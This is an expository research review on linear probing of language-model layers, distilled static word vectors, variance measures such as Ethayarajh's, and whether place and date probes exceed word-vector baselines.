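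At these positions, accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers, with no comparable drop at other positions in the same texts. The last tokens of ordinary multi-token words showed the same pattern in about 80,000 examples from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the early layers replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name, so information about the individual tokens fades.

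The drop is unlikely to come from having too few names in the probes' training data. Accuracy did not fall in the same way on the first and middle tokens of names, and the names' token sequences were about as rare in the training data as the other test sequences.

The team also tried to use the effect to list the words and names that a model treats as units, scoring token sequences by how much these probes' confidence dropped between the second and tenth blocks. In Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered for Llama-2 were words or names with several tokens, compared with 5% for Llama-3. Llama-3 has a vocabulary four times as large, which may explain some of the difference. For both models, the method missed the vast majority of such words and names in the text. The evidence for the erasure effect is therefore convincing on average, but the effect doesn't reliably show how a model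 treats any one phrase.

Probes that predict facts about names, such as which country a city is in, may become more accurate over the first several blocks even when the rest of the sentence contributes nothing. This happens because the model is combining the name's tokens or retrieving facts about it. To separate this from the effect of context, a researcher can run each name through the model twice, once in its sentence and once after a neutral opening that is the same for all names. A rise in accuracy that occurs in both runs comes from processing the name, and the difference between the two accuracy curves measures what the rest of the sentence adds.

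### What recent models retain of the word

Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's lemma and inflection, which helps to show how much of the original word remains as the layers add context. In English, their linear probes predicted the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, and did worse in deeper ones. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 or above throughout. Lemma accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, but stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers for Russian and Chinese.

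Li and Subramani propose that models keep inflection because it constrains the form of the text, and lose word identity as the vectors become more contextual. They also point out a simpler possibility, that lemmas are harder to predict because there are far more of them than inflections and many are rare.

A lemma probe can only recognise lemmas from its training data, which is why its selectivity was close to zero. The lemma curve therefore measures how recognisable each word still is, not what the model knows about its meaning.

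Li and Subramani also probed the output of attention before the model adds it to the residual stream. In the middle layers, accuracy for lemmas was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on these outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. One would expect this gap if attention mostly supplies information about other words, while the residual stream carries the word's own identity forward.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used the exact token as the label. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, along with two models that others had trained to produce text embeddings. Their probe first applies a linear map to the activation $h$ and then compares the result with every row of the input embedding matrix:

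$$\mathrm{score}_v(h)=\cos(Wh+b,\;E_v).$$

The probe selects the token with the highest score. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest around the middle of the model. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output.

The recovery is surprising because Feucht and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, accuracy for the current token in Llama-2-7B declined gradually with depth. The design of the probe may explain the difference. Feucht's team gave each vocabulary token its own trainable weights, while Rizwan and colleagues used the fixed rows of $E$ and initialized $W$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. Rizwan's team typically trained on at most 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, which is little data for a matrix with millions of entries, so the initialization could affect the result.

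Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 also have tied weights, so their last layers have to produce vectors that match rows of the input embedding matrix. Some of the recovery might come from activations returning to that matrix's coordinates, which would make the map easier to learn. Training both kinds of probe on the same activations would show whether this is right.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested word senses, which bear more directly on context. They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to choose among the 1,000 most common senses in a labelled corpus. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers and then partly recovered, and the later layers did no better than the early ones.

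The later layers may still add context. A sense label usually narrows the answer to one word or a few synonyms, so a probe that recognises "suit" has already excluded nearly all of the 1,000 senses. The score thus combines recognising the word with choosing among its meanings, and a drop in word recognition can hide an improvement in choosing the meaning. Comparing only occurrences of the same word, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for emphasis, would isolate the choice of meaning.

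### Are the middle layers strong or weak?

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, concludes that intermediate layers often give better representations than the final one. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) tested this on MTEB, a collection of text-embedding tasks that includes classification and retrieval. For each of three models, the best intermediate layer was at least 2% better on average than the last layer.

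Rizwan and colleagues also used MTEB and found that performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity fell at about 40 to 60% of the models' depth, then recovered in later layers. Reranking scores barely changed with depth, and clustering scores mostly rose, though unevenly.

Most of this disagreement comes from which layers are compared. Suppose a model scores 60 at 30% depth, 55 at 50%, 68 at 90% and 65 at the last layer. The best intermediate layer beats the last by three points, but the middle layer scores lowest. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores usually peaked in the last few layers but not always in the very last, which agrees with the claim that the final layer is often not the best choice. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing their scores also exaggerates its advantage somewhat.

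The two teams do disagree about compression. Both use prompt entropy, which measures how varied the token vectors in one text are. Let the rows of $Z$ be these vectors at some layer. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_T$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, scaled to add up to 1. A common version of the measure is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mu_i\log\mu_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if all the vectors lie along one line, and highest if they are equally long and point in unrelated directions. It typically falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Skean and colleagues associate the strongest representations with the compressed middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues found the strongest ones later, after the entropy had begun to rise.

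However, entropy is a poor measure of what a probe can find. For 50 orthogonal unit vectors, $H=\log 50\approx 3.9$. If one of them becomes 100 times as long, $H$ drops to about 0.05, but a probe on the other 49 would work just as well because they have not changed.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Li and Subramani found that a few principal components accounted for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This coincided with a small number of extremely large activation values, and probe accuracy remained high. Rizwan and colleagues also saw a valley in an embedding model whose entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy can't be the only cause.

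MTEB scores describe vectors for whole texts, so they don't show where to probe for a particular concept either. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) tests Gemma 3 and Qwen3 using human ratings of how concrete or abstract words are. Linear probes could separate the two extremes in shallow layers. For finer distinctions, words in the middle of the scale were the easiest to separate and very abstract words the hardest. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and declined towards the output. So in the same family of models, concreteness can be easiest to detect in the middle layers, where a token's identity can be hardest to recover.

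These ratings describe words in general, not particular uses of them, so the early rise may not come from context. Ghosh and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of context by comparing literal and figurative uses of the same noun, such as a bridge over a river and a bridge between cultures. In four model families, the early layers already separated the two uses. The middle and later layers represented concreteness along a single direction that was consistent across models.

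### Reading a layer curve

Most layer curves combine a few basic shapes, and each shape has at least two plausible explanations.

| Shape | Example | Common explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | inflection | the token's row already contains the concept | the probe recognises words from its training data |
| Early rise | literal or figurative use | nearby words determine the meaning | the layers assemble fragments or look up facts about the token |
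| Late rise | sentence meaning despite similar wording | the concept depends on how many words fit together | the probe detects what the model is about to write |
| Fall near the output | concreteness | the last layers specialise in prediction | the information remains but is less linear |

If a probe's score is already high at the first layer, the first check is to test it on words that were left out of its training data along with their variants. Even if the score stays high, a flat curve across layers doesn't show that context is irrelevant, because few English verb forms are as ambiguous as "put", which can be present or past. A separate curve for ambiguous forms would show whether the layers resolve the ambiguity.

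An early rise is good evidence of context only when the same words appear with both labels, as in the study of figurative nouns. Two uses of the same noun have identical fragments, so neither assembling the fragments nor a feed-forward layer that looks up information by token identity can explain a difference between them. For word-level labels such as concreteness, either could explain the rise, so it is necessary to compare results with and without a sentence.

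The example of a late rise comes from another test by Rizwan and colleagues, which measures distances between sentence vectors instead of training a probe. One set consists of "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", its paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a copy of the first sentence with "outside" in place of "inside". A layer passes if the vectors for the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third. Since the copy shares nearly all its words with the original, a layer can pass only if its vectors reflect more than shared vocabulary. Later layers passed more reliably, although failures remained common in the upper layers.

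A trained probe's accuracy can rise in late layers simply because those layers reflect the model's upcoming output. This largely explained the late rise for the letters inside tokens. Feucht and colleagues also found that probe accuracy for the next token increased with depth, as it must in a model that predicts that token. A researcher can test for this by probing at positions where the label has no bearing on the next token. If the late rise disappears there, it mostly reflected the upcoming output.

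Fine-tuning provides direct evidence that the training objective shapes the last layers. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, newly trained probes on the last layer scored 73.5% for semantic classes, down from 83.5% on the development set. The lower layers barely changed. The original probes scored only 7.2% on the fine-tuned last layer, so most of the information remained but in a different form.

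In decoders, probe accuracy may fall near the output because the final vector at "suit" is used to predict the next word rather than to describe a suit. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Subramani found the steepest decline for lemmas in BERT and other encoders, and BERT's final vector is used to predict the word at its own position. The encoders in their study also had vectors with fairly few dimensions, which makes it harder for a linear probe to separate many lemmas.

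Small neural networks recovered slightly more lemmas than linear probes at most depths, which is consistent with some of the information becoming less linear. But the networks also memorised more, so the difference is hard to interpret. Conditional probing, as in the RoBERTa experiment, can help show whether the layers are losing information about the word or about its context.

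## What do static vectors distilled from contextual models show?

A distilled static vector is a single vector for a word, computed from a contextual model's activations. Like a row of $E$, it is the same in every sentence, so the ceiling for static vectors applies to it too. But a row of $E$ is the model's input for a word, whereas a distilled vector is computed from the layers' outputs and can include information the layers add about the word. Comparing the two helps to separate the information a model stores about a word from the information it gets from the sentence.

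### Feeding the word alone

The simplest method is to give the model the word by itself and take the word's activation at some layer. If the tokeniser splits the word into pieces, the researcher has to reduce several vectors to one. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) tested taking the minimum, maximum or mean in each dimension, as well as using only the last piece's vector, and found that the mean worked best.

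Models are rarely trained on isolated words, so adding a short prompt can help. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested prompts on seven text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The main test, SimLex-999, again correlates the cosines of word vectors with human similarity ratings. With bare words, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.29 and voyage-3 scored −0.07. Putting "meaning:" before each word, as in "meaning: dog", raised the scores to 0.53 and 0.46.

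The paper's headline gains are larger, but they use the best prompt for each model and test, chosen after seeing the scores. The fixed prompt "meaning:" still improved all seven models on SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, and five of them on a third test. Tokenisation accounts for part of the effect, since a leading space alone raised the Qwen model's score to 0.50, but the prompt also helped the three models that ignore spaces. It contains no information about dogs, so whatever it adds must already be in the model.

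### Averaging over sentences

The most common method uses real sentences:

1. Collect $n$ sentences that contain the word $w$.
2. Run the model on each sentence $c_i$ and take the word's activation $h^l(w,c_i)$ at layer $l$, averaging over its pieces if there are several.
3. Average the results:

$$s^l(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h^l(w,c_i).$$

Bommasani and co-authors wanted to apply tools designed for word2vec to newer models, and the method is still used. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) averaged each noun's vectors across 50 sentences, for 5,000 nouns in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then subtracted the mean vector of the whole vocabulary.

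*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses the first principal component of a word's activations instead of their average. This method stacks the activations into a matrix, with one row per occurrence, and takes the direction that captures the largest share of their squared length. If the activations share a large part that the researcher does not subtract, this direction is close to that of their average. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to choose which way it points.

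### Training against a teacher

A static vector can also learn from a contextual model without being an average of its activations. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, adapted a method from the word2vec family. For each sentence, they average the teacher model's last-layer activations into a context vector $c$. They then adjust the static vector $u_w$ of each word in the sentence, along with those of ten randomly drawn words $w'$, to reduce the loss

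$$\log\big(1+e^{-u_w\cdot c}\big)+\sum_{w'}\log\big(1+e^{\,u_{w'}\cdot c}\big).$$

The loss is low when $u_w\cdot c$ is high for words that occur in the sentence and low for the random ones. Like a row of the unembedding matrix, $u_w$ scores a word by its dot product with a summary of the context. However, the teacher's input includes the target word, so $c$ already contains some information about it. Hiding the word would avoid this but require a separate run of the teacher for every word. In a second version, the teacher's input is the whole paragraph, and only the activations from the target's sentence go into $c$.

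Model2Vec, described in Minish's *Model2Vec Introduction blogpost* (2024), needs no text. A sentence encoder, a transformer trained to produce vectors for whole sentences, processes each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary separately. Principal component analysis then reduces the number of dimensions, and a weight based on each token's frequency rank shrinks the vectors of common tokens. The vector for a new sentence is the mean of its tokens' vectors.

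Later versions train the vectors further, so that their mean over a text matches the sentence encoder's own output. According to *The Fastest State-of-the-Art Static Embeddings in the World*, the documentation of the software, they also replace the rank weights with

$$\text{weight}=\frac{0.001}{0.001+p},$$

where $p$ is the token's probability in the training corpus. A token that makes up 5% of the text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a very rare one a weight close to 1. This is sensible for sentence vectors but awkward for probing, because a vector's length now depends on frequency by design. A probe should therefore use the vectors before weighting, or rescale them all to the same length.

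### Are they better than GloVe and fastText?

Bommasani and colleagues found that averaged BERT vectors matched human similarity ratings better than word2vec and GloVe did. With a million sentences, the 24-layer BERT scored 0.52 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.44 for word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe. They chose the best layer separately for each test, but a single fixed layer of this model also beat both older methods on all four tests. Averages from the smaller GPT-2 models, however, scored below word2vec on three of the four.

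These comparisons mix the effects of the method and the training text, since the older vectors were trained on different corpora. Gupta and Jaggi reduced this difference by training static vectors on the same 1.28 billion words of Wikipedia they used for distillation. Their baselines include skip-gram, a standard form of word2vec, and Sent2Vec, which predicts a word from the rest of its sentence. The first two rows of the table are ready-made vectors trained on much more text. The last column averages five tests, including a small one not shown.

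| | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | Rare words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| fastText | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Skip-gram, same text | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Sent2Vec, same text | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| BERT, averaged (layer 3) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| BERT as teacher (paragraphs) | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

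Averaged BERT vectors have a mean score across the tests no higher than that of skip-gram vectors from the same text. They are clearly better on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, which test for similarity ("car" and "automobile") rather than association ("car" and "road"), and worse on the other two tests shown. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to either side, because Gupta and Jaggi tuned the settings of skip-gram and Sent2Vec on these same tests, while BERT had already been trained on its own corpus of about 3.3 billion tokens.

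The static vectors trained against BERT performed best on average across six sentence-classification tasks. A small neural network using them was 79.9% accurate, compared with 78.0% for averaged BERT vectors and about 78% for GloVe and fastText. BERT itself, fine-tuned on each task, reached 85.7%.

Ethayarajh's principal-component vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe and fastText on six of nine tests. The vectors from GPT-2 did much worse on most of the tests. The absolute scores are not comparable with those above, since GloVe scored only 0.19 on SimLex-999 in this experiment.

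### Layers and numbers of sentences

A word's activations vary from sentence to sentence. Let $V$ be their variance summed over all dimensions. If we estimate the word's true mean by averaging its activations over $n$ independent sentences, the expected squared error is $V/n$. Layers in which activations vary more therefore need more sentences for the same accuracy.

The results of Bommasani and colleagues fit this. Their sentence counts are totals for 2,005 words, so 100,000 sentences is about 50 per word. With 100,000 sentences, the first few layers gave the best vectors, and scores dropped sharply in later layers. With more sentences, the best layer was usually deeper in the model. For the 24-layer BERT on SimLex-999, the best layer was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million.

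The gains also shrink with more text, as the formula predicts. In the 12-layer BERT, going from 10,000 to 100,000 sentences raised the SimLex-999 score from 0.46 to 0.50, but going to a million raised it only to 0.51. Gupta and Jaggi found the same levelling off as they increased the text to all of Wikipedia, while the vectors trained against a teacher were either well ahead or still improving faster.

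In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear probes instead of cosines on ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. The probes predicted 58 measures of English words, including concreteness, emotional tone and the age at which people learn the word. They compared representations of the word alone, representations of the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and the average of its representations over 50 sentences.

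With some context, the probes explained a larger share of the variance in all 58 measures, with a median increase of about 0.11. Averaging over sentences worked best. Context seems to bring out word-level information that the model represents poorly when the word stands alone. Disambiguation cannot directly explain the gain, because each word has the same label in every sentence.

The method of making the vectors also changed how scores varied by layer. Vectors for isolated words had more pronounced peaks in later layers, while vectors made with context kept 80 to 90% of their best score over much of the model. The final layer was not the best for any combination of measure and model. Whether a concept appears to be located in a certain layer may therefore depend on how the researcher made the vectors.

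### What "less than 5% of the variance" means

These good scores seem to conflict with Ethayarajh's best-known result. In every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a static vector explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. Ethayarajh concluded that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case.

The measure behind this figure is the maximum explainable variance. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the word's activations in different sentences, it is

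$$\mathrm{MEV}(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

This is the share that lies along the single best direction. Ethayarajh then subtracts the same share for a random mixture of words, to correct for directions that all words have in common.

The printed formula does not subtract the word's mean vector first, and it makes a great difference whether one does. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the average squared length of a word's activations into two parts:

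$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}_{Q}=\underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\,h\|^2}_{M}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}\,h\|^2}_{V}.$$

$M$ is the squared length of the mean vector, which is the same in every sentence, and $V$ is the spread around that mean. In layer 6 of BERT, "winked" has $Q=485.6$ and $M=404.5$, so $M$ is 83% of $Q$. For "once", which occurs in more varied contexts, the share is 49%.

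If the mean is left in, the maximum explainable variance is at least $M/Q$, because the direction of the mean alone captures that much. The uncorrected value would then be at least 83% for "winked" and 49% for "once". Yet Ethayarajh reports averages below 5% for BERT even before the correction. Such low averages make sense only if the calculation removed the mean, as software for principal component analysis normally does. The calculation of the benchmark vectors presumably kept the mean, since a direction computed without it should contain little information about the word.

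With the mean removed, the measure no longer shows how well a static vector could replace the activations. Suppose a word's activation is always the same long vector plus slight noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. The mean could then replace the activations almost perfectly, but the best direction accounts for only 1/768 (0.13%) of the remaining variance. A word with two sharply different senses could score far higher, although a single vector would represent it badly. A Stanford AI Lab post about the paper gives 100% as the expected value for a word that context does not affect at all, but this is true only if the mean is not removed.

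The correction can also hide a large effect. In most layers of GPT-2, the uncorrected value was around 30%, but random mixtures of words scored about as high, so subtracting their score left little.

One can divide the variance of all activations in a corpus into a part between the words' means and a part within words. The share between words is how much word identity explains, and so the most that static vectors could explain. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that this share falls with depth in all six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 they tested. Ethayarajh was therefore right that deeper layers are more contextual, but the figure of 5% greatly understates what a static vector preserves.

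### A concept can occupy a tiny share of the variance

Even a correctly measured share of variance would not limit what a probe can find. Take vectors with 768 dimensions and independent noise of variance 1 in each. Garment words have a mean of $+3$ on the first axis and all other words a mean of $-3$, with equally many of both. The difference between the classes adds a variance of $3^2=9$ to the total noise of 768, so its share is

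$$\frac{9}{9+768}\approx 1.2\%.$$

A probe that uses only the first axis, with a threshold of zero, makes a mistake when the noise exceeds 3 in the wrong direction. This happens for 0.13% of the vectors, so the probe is 99.9% accurate. It gives zero weight to the other 767 axes, which account for nearly all the variance. Doubling the number of dimensions would halve the concept's share of the variance without changing the accuracy.

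A real probe has to learn the right axis from training examples, and averaging makes this easier. If the noise comes from the sentences and is independent between them, averaging over 50 sentences reduces its total variance from 768 to about 15.4. The difference between the classes stays at 9, so its share of the total rises to 37%. The concept was already linearly decodable before averaging, but a probe now needs fewer training words to find it. This may be one reason averages do well in probing experiments, as Zhao and colleagues found for BERT's semantic classes.

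The same arithmetic applies to concepts that depend on the sentence. The legal and clothing uses of "suit" might differ along one direction that accounts for 1% of the word's variance, and a probe on single occurrences could still separate them almost perfectly.

### What averaging hides

Suppose that the clothing uses of "suit" lie at $+3$ on the garment axis and the legal uses at $-3$. In a corpus where 10% of the uses are about clothing, the average is

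$$0.1\times 3+0.9\times(-3)=-2.4.$$

A probe would confidently classify "suit" as a non-garment, although the model recognises the clothing sense whenever it occurs. With sentences from fashion magazines, the same model could give an average near $+3$. With an even mix of senses, the average would be zero, halfway between the two classes and typical of neither. The result therefore depends as much on how often each sense occurs in the chosen sentences as on what the model represents. Bommasani and colleagues suggest drawing the sentences from the field where the vectors will be used. This is good advice for an application, but it makes the result even more specific to one corpus.

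In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind in vectors trained directly on text. They gave words such as "run" separate vectors for their noun and verb uses. With 300 dimensions and a narrow context window, this raised the score on SimVerb-3500 from 0.341 to 0.370. When they averaged each word's vectors, weighted by frequency, the score fell to 0.337. Distilled averages mix parts of speech in the same way, but they may lose more or less than this.

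Averaged vectors also carry some information about word frequency. Normalisation keeps $Q$ nearly constant across words in the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, so a word whose activations vary more must have a shorter mean vector. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the activations of frequent words tend to vary more. A probe can therefore partly infer a word's frequency from the length of its mean vector, so the check with all vectors scaled to length one matters here too.

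### The gap between a distilled vector and the input embedding

Minish compared a sentence encoder's input embeddings with its outputs for the same tokens, fed in one at a time. Without processing, the outputs scored 49.0 on word similarity and the input embeddings scored 40.5. After dimension reduction and frequency weighting, the outputs scored 49.2 and the input embeddings 34.5.

The layers received only the token, without a sentence, so context cannot explain why the cosines of their output vectors match human judgements better. In this sense, some of the model's knowledge about words is in the weights of its layers rather than in its input table. Bochkov's models with fixed index codes are the extreme case, where practically all of this knowledge has to be in the layers. But the layers may just rearrange information that $E$ already contains. A cosine cannot distinguish this from newly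 added information, and a linear probe can do so only partly, because $E$ may contain information in a nonlinear form.

However, the advantage is not general, since the unprocessed inputs and outputs scored almost the same across all of Minish's benchmarks (41.0 and 40.8). The choice of model also matters, as the outputs of ordinary BERT scored only 26.7 on word similarity. BERT did not learn to produce a useful vector for a lone token, so a poor result from this method is weak evidence that its layers lack the knowledge.

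A gap between an averaged vector and the input embedding is harder to interpret, because the words near $w$ in the chosen sentences can explain part of it, as they probably did for BERT's first-layer averages. One way to check is to take the mean input embedding of the other words in each sentence, then average these means over the same sentences. Concatenating the result with $w$'s row of $E$ gives a baseline that contains information about the word and its surrounding words but nothing from the layers. If a probe on the distilled vectors still does better on new words, the layers have contributed something. Static vectors trained only on word co-occurrence, which Barenholtz uses as a control, are a stronger baseline because they draw on far more text.

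Measuring sensitivity to the sentence requires occurrence-level labels and a comparison between the distilled vector and the individual activations it was made from, so none of these gaps measures it. If a probe recognises garments equally well from both, the layers may encode much about "jacket" that is missing from $E$, but the surrounding sentence has added nothing that the probe could use.

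## How much of a successful probe on hidden layers is already in word vectors?

Some of the best-known results from probing hidden layers concern places and dates, pain, and emotions. In each case, the researchers argued that the model represents more than associations between words. Barenholtz repeated these analyses with static word vectors, which contain only such associations.

### Maps, timelines, pain and emotions

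Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the activations of Llama-2 models encode locations and dates. They collected the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with four other datasets, including New York City landmarks and newspaper headlines. They ran each name through the model, took the activation at its last token and trained a ridge regression to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a historical figure's year of death.

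At 60% depth in the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world and 84% in year of death, but only 36% in the coordinates of places in New York. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics and had the basic ingredients of a world model.

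Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, studied 25 open-weight models. Their main dataset has 200 short texts that end in "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensations or neutral events. At each layer, the team subtracted the mean activation for the controls from the mean for the pain texts:

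$$v=\bar h_{\text{pain}}-\bar h_{\text{control}}.$$

They then removed from $v$ the directions in which the controls varied most. They scored the resulting direction by its AUC, the probability that a random pain text scores higher on it than a random control. On held-out texts, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5.

The emotion study is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). As Barenholtz describes it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and was told never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The team computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on that emotion's stories. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), these directions generalise across contexts, and steering the model with them changes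 its preferences and how often it misbehaves. Sofroniew's team calls the states "functional emotions" but, as *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes, does not claim that Claude feels anything.

### Place and time without hidden layers

For places and figures, Barenholtz kept the original names, training and test split, and type of probe. The simplest baseline represents each name as the average of its words' GloVe vectors. Barenholtz also probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, including their embedding layers, which Gurnee and Tegmark had not tested.

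Another baseline is Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article. An article's vector is trained to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. Only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have these vectors, so the table puts their scores in a separate group, with the other scores recomputed on the same items. All values are $R^2$ on test items.

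| | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test items with a GloVe vector** | | | |
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B, embedding layer, last token | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average of input embeddings | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best hidden layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding layer, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
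| Llama-2-7B, average of input embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, best hidden layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| **Test items with an entity vector** | | | |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of word vectors | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best hidden layer | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, best hidden layer | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A probe can thus explain about half of the variance in location before any layer runs, even from the last token alone. One reason may be the kinds of places in the dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it contains far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, so a name ending in "station" is a good clue to longitude.

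The average of Llama-2's input embeddings is a better baseline than GloVe for measuring what the layers add, because it comes from the same model. GloVe is a separate model trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, while Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The difference between GloVe's score and that of a hidden layer of Llama-2 therefore reflects the training text and training method as well as the layers. The GloVe score does show that simple word associations are enough for a probe to recover rough locations.

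By that measure, hidden layers add a great deal. The average of the input embeddings leaves 47% of the variance in latitude unexplained, and the best hidden layer accounts for about three quarters of that. This gain doesn't come from having more dimensions, since reducing Llama-2's activations to 300 dimensions, the same number as GloVe, lowers the latitude score only from 0.88 to 0.86. Adding static word vectors to the activations raises no score by more than 0.01, so conditional probing would give nearly the same gains over these vectors as subtracting their scores from those of the activations.

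This gain could still come from assembling names out of several tokens. Barenholtz argues that it cannot, because the input average already includes every token, but a probe on an average only adds up fixed scores for the separate tokens. It scores "Columbia" and "University" separately, although only the combination identifies a campus in New York.

The entity vector results suggest that identifying the place or person matters a lot. Entity vectors score 0.79 on latitude, compared with 0.61 for word vectors from the same training run, and come within 0.02 of Llama-2 on year of death. However, the comparison with language models is uneven, because each entity vector already belongs to a known person or place, whereas a language model has to work this out from the name. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied much of the test data. Barenholtz therefore presents them as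 proof that static associations can be sufficient, not as a fair comparison with the models.

Predictions with equal $R^2$ scores can also differ widely in accuracy. On places, the entity vectors match Pythia's $R^2$, but their predictions have a median error of 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama-2. Since $R^2$ depends on squared errors, a few very large mistakes can offset better accuracy on most places. Predictions from Pythia's hidden layer are therefore considerably more accurate for a typical place than the table suggests.

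### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why training on word associations can produce a map at all. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn vectors that approximately reproduce the main patterns in

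$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that for the names of years, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two years are. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the vectors are then waves over time, with the slowest waves the strongest. The same idea applies to places, with waves across a map. A linear probe can add up a few slow waves to approximate a straight line from early to late or from south to north. As with the number tokens, the sum may miss the exact value but is accurate enough for a rough date or location.

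When the team removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August".

The same geometry appears in the hidden layers of large language models, where context can change it. "May" is both a month and a common verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory does not yet explain this.

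These results show that statistics about which words occur together can themselves have the shape of a map. Finding a map in a model therefore does not show whether the model has learned superficial statistics or a representation of the real world, the two alternatives that Gurnee and Tegmark posed.

Barenholtz looked for individual words that might explain the effect. Places further east had GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". But no single group of words accounts for most of the signal. Removing the directions spanned by country names lowered the latitude score by only 0.095, compared with an average of 0.032 for matched sets of random words.

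### Countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own interpretation. Suppose the model has a separate direction $u_c$ for each country $c$, at right angles to the others, and a place's activation contains only the direction for its own country. With each $u_c$ of length one, a probe could use the weights

$$w=\sum_c \text{latitude}_c\,u_c$$

to assign every place the average latitude of its country. The model would then represent only which country a place is in. The probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels.

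Barenholtz calculated that predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting each historical figure's year of death as the average for their true century gives an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00. A high $R^2$ therefore mainly shows that a probe can tell countries or centuries apart.

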